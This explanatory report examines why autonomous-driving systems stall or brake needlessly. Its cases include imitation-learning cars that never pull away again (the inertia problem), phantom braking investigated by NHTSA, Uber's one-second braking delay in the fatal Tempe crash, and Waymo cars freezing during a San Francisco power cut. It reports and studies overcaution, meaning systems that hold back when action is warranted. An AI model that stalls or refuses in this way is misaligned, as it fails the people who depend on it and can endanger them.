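All three models scored best with 25% or 50% staged danger and worse with more. Overcaution does not explain the decline in UniAD, which at 75% covered exactly as much of the route as it did with no staged danger. Its score fell because its plans were rougher and more often left the road or led to collisions. The share of its plans that met the comfort limits dropped from 81% to 40%. At 100%, only 57% of its plans were free of collisions, down from 75%.

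Ten scenes and one training run per mixture are too few to locate the best share, and some of the variation in the results must be chance. The curve also applies only to favourable staged dangers, since almost every attack had a known escape that the training data showed to the model.

### Labelling a failure with the right answer

When a reinforcement learner crashes, the penalty indicates that something it did was bad, but not what it should have done. The models in the mixture experiment learned by imitation instead. For each dangerous moment, a planner chose a safe path as the label. The candidates included the recorded drive and various ways of slowing down or moving aside.

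The planner's order of priorities discourages both overcaution and hesitation. It first labels as many moments as possible, then favours sequences of paths that change decision least often. Next, it favours more distance from other road users, but only up to 0.48 metres. It breaks any remaining ties by choosing the path with the gentlest manoeuvre. A model that learns to copy these labels is therefore not trained on examples of dithering or needlessly wide berths.

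In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the car's own mistakes. They let half-trained policies drive badly in simulation, add random errors to the controls, and record what an expert policy would have done at every moment. They also script specific mistakes by replacing the expert's decision with the opposite one for a few steps, so that, for example, the car keeps accelerating when it should brake. They do this only while the expert could still stop in time, so every scripted mistake is recoverable.

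In other cases the car brakes when it should go. For example, it might wait at a junction although the way is clear. The recording then shows a stationary car, and every step is labelled "accelerate". A training set made up only of crashes contains many situations that call for stopping but no examples of a car that has stopped for too long, so it can't teach the policy how to get moving again.

The expert also supplies a value for each situation, which is the total reward it would expect to earn from there. Qu and colleagues use this value instead of the rewards the bad drivers actually earned. Suppose that entering a gap in traffic is worth 50 points if the car gets through and nothing if it crashes, while waiting is worth 30. If six out of ten weak drivers crash in the gap, their average reward for entering is 20, and the car learns to wait. A capable expert would always get through, so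 its value for entering is 50, and the car learns to go. The expert's value can be too high, though, if the finished car doesn't drive as well as the expert.

The car then plans with a learned model of what will happen next. Ten times a second, it compares many possible sequences of actions over the next 1.6 seconds and scores each by

> predicted reward − penalty for the predicted probability of a collision

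The penalty has an upper limit, so no prediction of danger, however extreme, can outweigh everything else by an unlimited amount.

Parts of this design could still produce excess caution. When recordings end at a collision, Qu and colleagues sample extra training windows so that the collision appears at every distance from 1 to 16 steps ahead. Otherwise, the collision would appear only at the far end of a window. The extra windows also make collisions more common in training than in driving, which could inflate the predicted risk. Qu and colleagues also train the risk estimate so that harder braking does not raise it. This assumption is usually right, but it is wrong when another car is following too closely. The expert used by Mei and colleagues accelerates in that situation.

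A later stage should partly correct the inflated risk estimates. The system updates them using its own driving, where collisions should be rarer than in the staged data. The correction will probably be incomplete, because every update also includes some of the original data so that the system can still recognize crashes.

Qu and colleagues report that the risk estimate predicted collisions in recorded driving without false alarms. In CARLA, another driving simulator, the complete system covered 95% of its routes on average, so the car probably didn't get stuck often. The task was easier than real driving because the system received a view from above with the positions of nearby road users already marked. The result also reflects the planner and the later updates, so it doesn't show how much the labels for needless waiting contributed.

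The method needs an expert that can choose an action in any situation, including ones it would never have got into itself. A program in a simulator can do this at every step. Qu and colleagues suggest that a safety driver on a test track could also work, as long as the car's mistakes remained recoverable.

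## Cars that stop without cause and a car that braked too late

Qu and colleagues scripted a fault into their training data in which a car waits although the way is clear. This problem was known well before 2026. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found that cars trained to imitate a careful driver sometimes stopped and never set off again. The careful driver did not crash, so failure data can't have caused these stalls. Their cause is also much better understood than the cause of needless braking on public roads.

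### The inertia problem

Codevilla and colleagues recorded a careful driving program in the CARLA simulator ten times a second and trained a neural network to copy its steering, throttle and brake. The program had access to the position of every car and pedestrian, while the network received one camera image, the car's speed and a direction such as "turn left".

Suppose the program waits 20 seconds at a red light, which produces 200 recorded steps. The right action is to stay still on 199 of them and to pull away on the last. A network that ignores the light and stays still whenever its speed is zero will be right on 99.5% of these steps. When that network drives, however, it never moves again after stopping, because it applies no throttle while its speed is zero. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*.

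Their test, NoCrash, has 25 routes at each of three traffic levels. The car drives them in the training town and in a new one, in familiar and unfamiliar weather. A run fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time. The researchers blamed inertia if the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

They expected more training data to help, but stalls became more common as they increased the data from 2 hours of driving to 100. The table compares networks trained on 10 and 100 hours.

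| Test | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Out of time, 10 hours | Out of time, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather, no traffic | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New town, familiar weather, no traffic | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and weather, no traffic | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

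In the third row, the network trained on ten times as much data ran out of time in 42% of runs, even though there was no traffic to wait for. It also crossed 78% of traffic lights on red, compared with 64% for the 10-hour network, so greater care at lights doesn't explain the timeouts. In the second row, however, the network with more data stalled less often.

All the data came from one town. Codevilla and colleagues argue that enlarging such a dataset mostly adds more of the same common behaviour, and that its variety grows too slowly to keep pace with its size. A network can then learn a very strong link between zero speed and no throttle. In an unfamiliar town, that link may be the most reliable cue it has.

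Unlike a training set with too many failures, this one had the correct base rate, because careful drivers do stay still on nearly every step of a wait. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds of staying still would make the car pull away more readily, but on red as well as on green. The network distinguishes poorly between the two and needs to learn what the driver was waiting for. Adding crashes to the training set or removing them would not teach it that.

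Codevilla and colleagues tried to fix this by making the network also predict the car's speed from the image alone. The image-processing part then has to pick up visual cues such as free space and the state of traffic lights, and the network relies less on the speed reading. In the new town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% without traffic, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still stalled.

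Chance also made some cars more cautious than others. The researchers trained two networks on identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. One network crashed more often, while the other completed more routes but ran out of time more often and tended to stop when nothing threatened it. A single overcautious car is therefore weak evidence that its training data was skewed.

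### Copying the last action

Like a speed reading, the car's recent history can show a network what the driver was just doing, and repeating that action is nearly always right. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) cites earlier studies in which networks given this history drove worse than networks without it.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) treats inertia as a special case of this *copycat problem*. To remedy it, the paper concentrates training on the moments when the driver's action changes, such as when a light turns green. This is also rebalancing, but here it makes a car less hesitant because the rare examples call for moving.

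*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) tested for copying directly. The researchers took moments when the car was moving and the network's output was to keep going, then replaced the recent images with images from a stationary car. A network that copies will treat the car as stopped and keep it stopped. The paper's own network still did this in 16.18% of cases, a lower rate than the earlier methods had.

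Researchers disagree about the underlying fault. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) classes both problems as causal confusion, in which a network mistakes a by-product of the driver's decision for its cause. It also cites a paper that attributes them instead to feedback between a car's actions and what it encounters next. No one has shown that a fix for one form of the problem works for another. The general but expensive remedy is to have an expert label the learner's own mistakes, as Qu and colleagues did.

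In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) used this remedy in simulation. When their car made too little progress for a long time, an expert took over, and the software recorded how the expert got the car moving. On long routes, average completion rose from 70% to 83%. The training also added many examples of avoiding collisions, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the restarts. Before the extra training, about 80% of the car's failed routes on another test involved collisions, so stalling wasn't its main weakness.

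Cars that learn without a human or expert to copy can also stop unnecessarily. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a policy that sometimes stops halfway through a tight turn with room to continue. It also gets into standoffs in which it and an oncoming car both brake and neither moves again. The researchers suspect the tight turns were unlike anything on the maps it had trained on.

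A driving model can be slow to start without being cautious. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), when a model called LMDrive started from a standstill, it usually failed to clear a junction with traffic lights in the time allowed, but it drove straight through a constant red light.

### Needless braking on public roads

On public roads, drivers usually complain of sudden braking with nothing ahead, which they call *phantom braking*. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints over nine months and an estimated 416,000 vehicles. By May there were 758 complaints, according to a letter from NHTSA (2022) to Tesla.

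The regulator closed the investigation, which by then covered 695,000 vehicles, on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 1,182 complaints to the regulator and 25,731 reports from Tesla. After removing duplicates, that leaves about 25,900 incidents, none of which involved a crash.

In a typical complaint, a car on cruise control at motorway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

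NHTSA's reasons for closing the case include "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and a fall in reports to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The fall is encouraging, but complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake. They rose around the time of news coverage and the opening of the investigation, and they more than doubled between February and May 2022, even though Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March. NHTSA also states that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

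Some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Radar can help confirm that a road is clear when a camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. If the training data also contained too few harmless shadows, the car would have the same fault as the comment filters whose training data lacked harmless uses of "gay". This is speculation, because NHTSA's account does not discuss the training data. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) refers to 148 clips already classed as false slowdowns. Replaying such clips through differently trained versions of the software would be a good way to test the idea.

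The causes are clearer in recalls. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update led to false collision warnings and emergency braking. The stated cause was a communication error (Claims Journal, 2021). NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* attributes premature braking in several 2025 and 2026 models to front-camera software. According to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems in August 2024 because they might brake when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

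False braking can be far more dangerous in a heavy vehicle. NHTSA lists 347 reported incidents in its investigation of emergency braking in Daimler trucks, including 24 crashes and one fatal incident. It says the system may misidentify an object and command a stop. Of the cases discussed here, this one is the closest to a detector that mistakes harmless inputs for dangerous ones.

None of these records shows that skewed training data caused the braking. "Software" could mean a network trained on unrepresentative examples, a threshold set too low, or an ordinary programming error, and investigators can close a case without finding out which.

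### Five seconds in Tempe

Engineers can reduce needless braking by making a car wait for confirmation before it brakes, but waiting can be dangerous, as a crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed on the evening of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo driving itself with an operator behind the wheel, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded. The table follows its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

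| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | nowhere |
| 4.2 | vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
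| 1.5 | unknown object | nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. As a result, she appeared stationary to the software even though she was walking steadily across the road. The software also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classed her as a pedestrian.

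The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began *action suppression*, a one-second delay in braking while it checked the hazard and searched for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began.

When the one-second wait ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Another rule allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 mph.

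The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres away. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber allowed, would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. Removing the delay alone would therefore have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

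The rules were worse in combination. The software declared an emergency only when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision, and then it waited a second. By then the permitted braking would normally be even less adequate, so the car would brake hard only if the hazard had moved or a new path had opened up.

The car's original Volvo safety system could also brake automatically, but Uber had it switched off whenever the test software was driving. The companies said that the two systems' radars might interfere and that the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, partly because slowing the car would have given her time to get clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation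 assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Uber's design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, which changes the best threshold for braking. Suppose a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop. If the operator prevents 99% of the crashes that the software would otherwise cause, a failure by the software to brake in an emergency is on average only 100 times as bad as a needless stop. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. The actual operator looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. If she could prevent a crash only when looking up, a failure to brake would be on average 3,400 times as bad as a needless stop. The threshold would fall to about 0.03%, and a delay in braking that was reasonable with an attentive operator could be reckless.

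The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only soften a collision. Uber also made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while the test software was driving.

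### Robotaxis in a power cut

Waiting for confirmation can also stop traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

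A small rise in demand can cause long waits in a system like this. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits, but at 60 the backlog grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait five minutes. Each car may be following a sensible rule, since a short pause at a dark junction does little harm. But pausing does more harm as more cars block the road, so a threshold chosen for a minor outage is too cautious in a major one.

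Waymo says it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its operations and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy is to tell the cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross more decisively. The company doesn't say how many cars got stuck, or for how long. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society urges Waymo to be much more open about such incidents.

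### Caution that someone wrote down

Engineers chose Uber's one-second delay and Waymo's confirmation checks, and could state their reasons. Stopping when in doubt is normal practice in the industry, as Fortune (2025) notes. Neither case is evidence that a car learned to be too cautious from skewed data. In the inertia problem, by contrast, nobody wrote a rule to keep the cars still, and the researchers had to retrain the network to change the behaviour.

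Engineers can check whether a written rule made a car stop by replaying the recorded sensor data with the rule switched off. If the car would now go, the rule was holding it back; otherwise, the cause lies in what the car perceives or has learned. Both causes can contribute to the same stop. A rule may make a car ask for help whenever its confidence is low, while training on too many dangerous junctions has made its confidence lower than it should be. Relaxing the rule would then get the traffic moving, but the car would still overestimate the risk.
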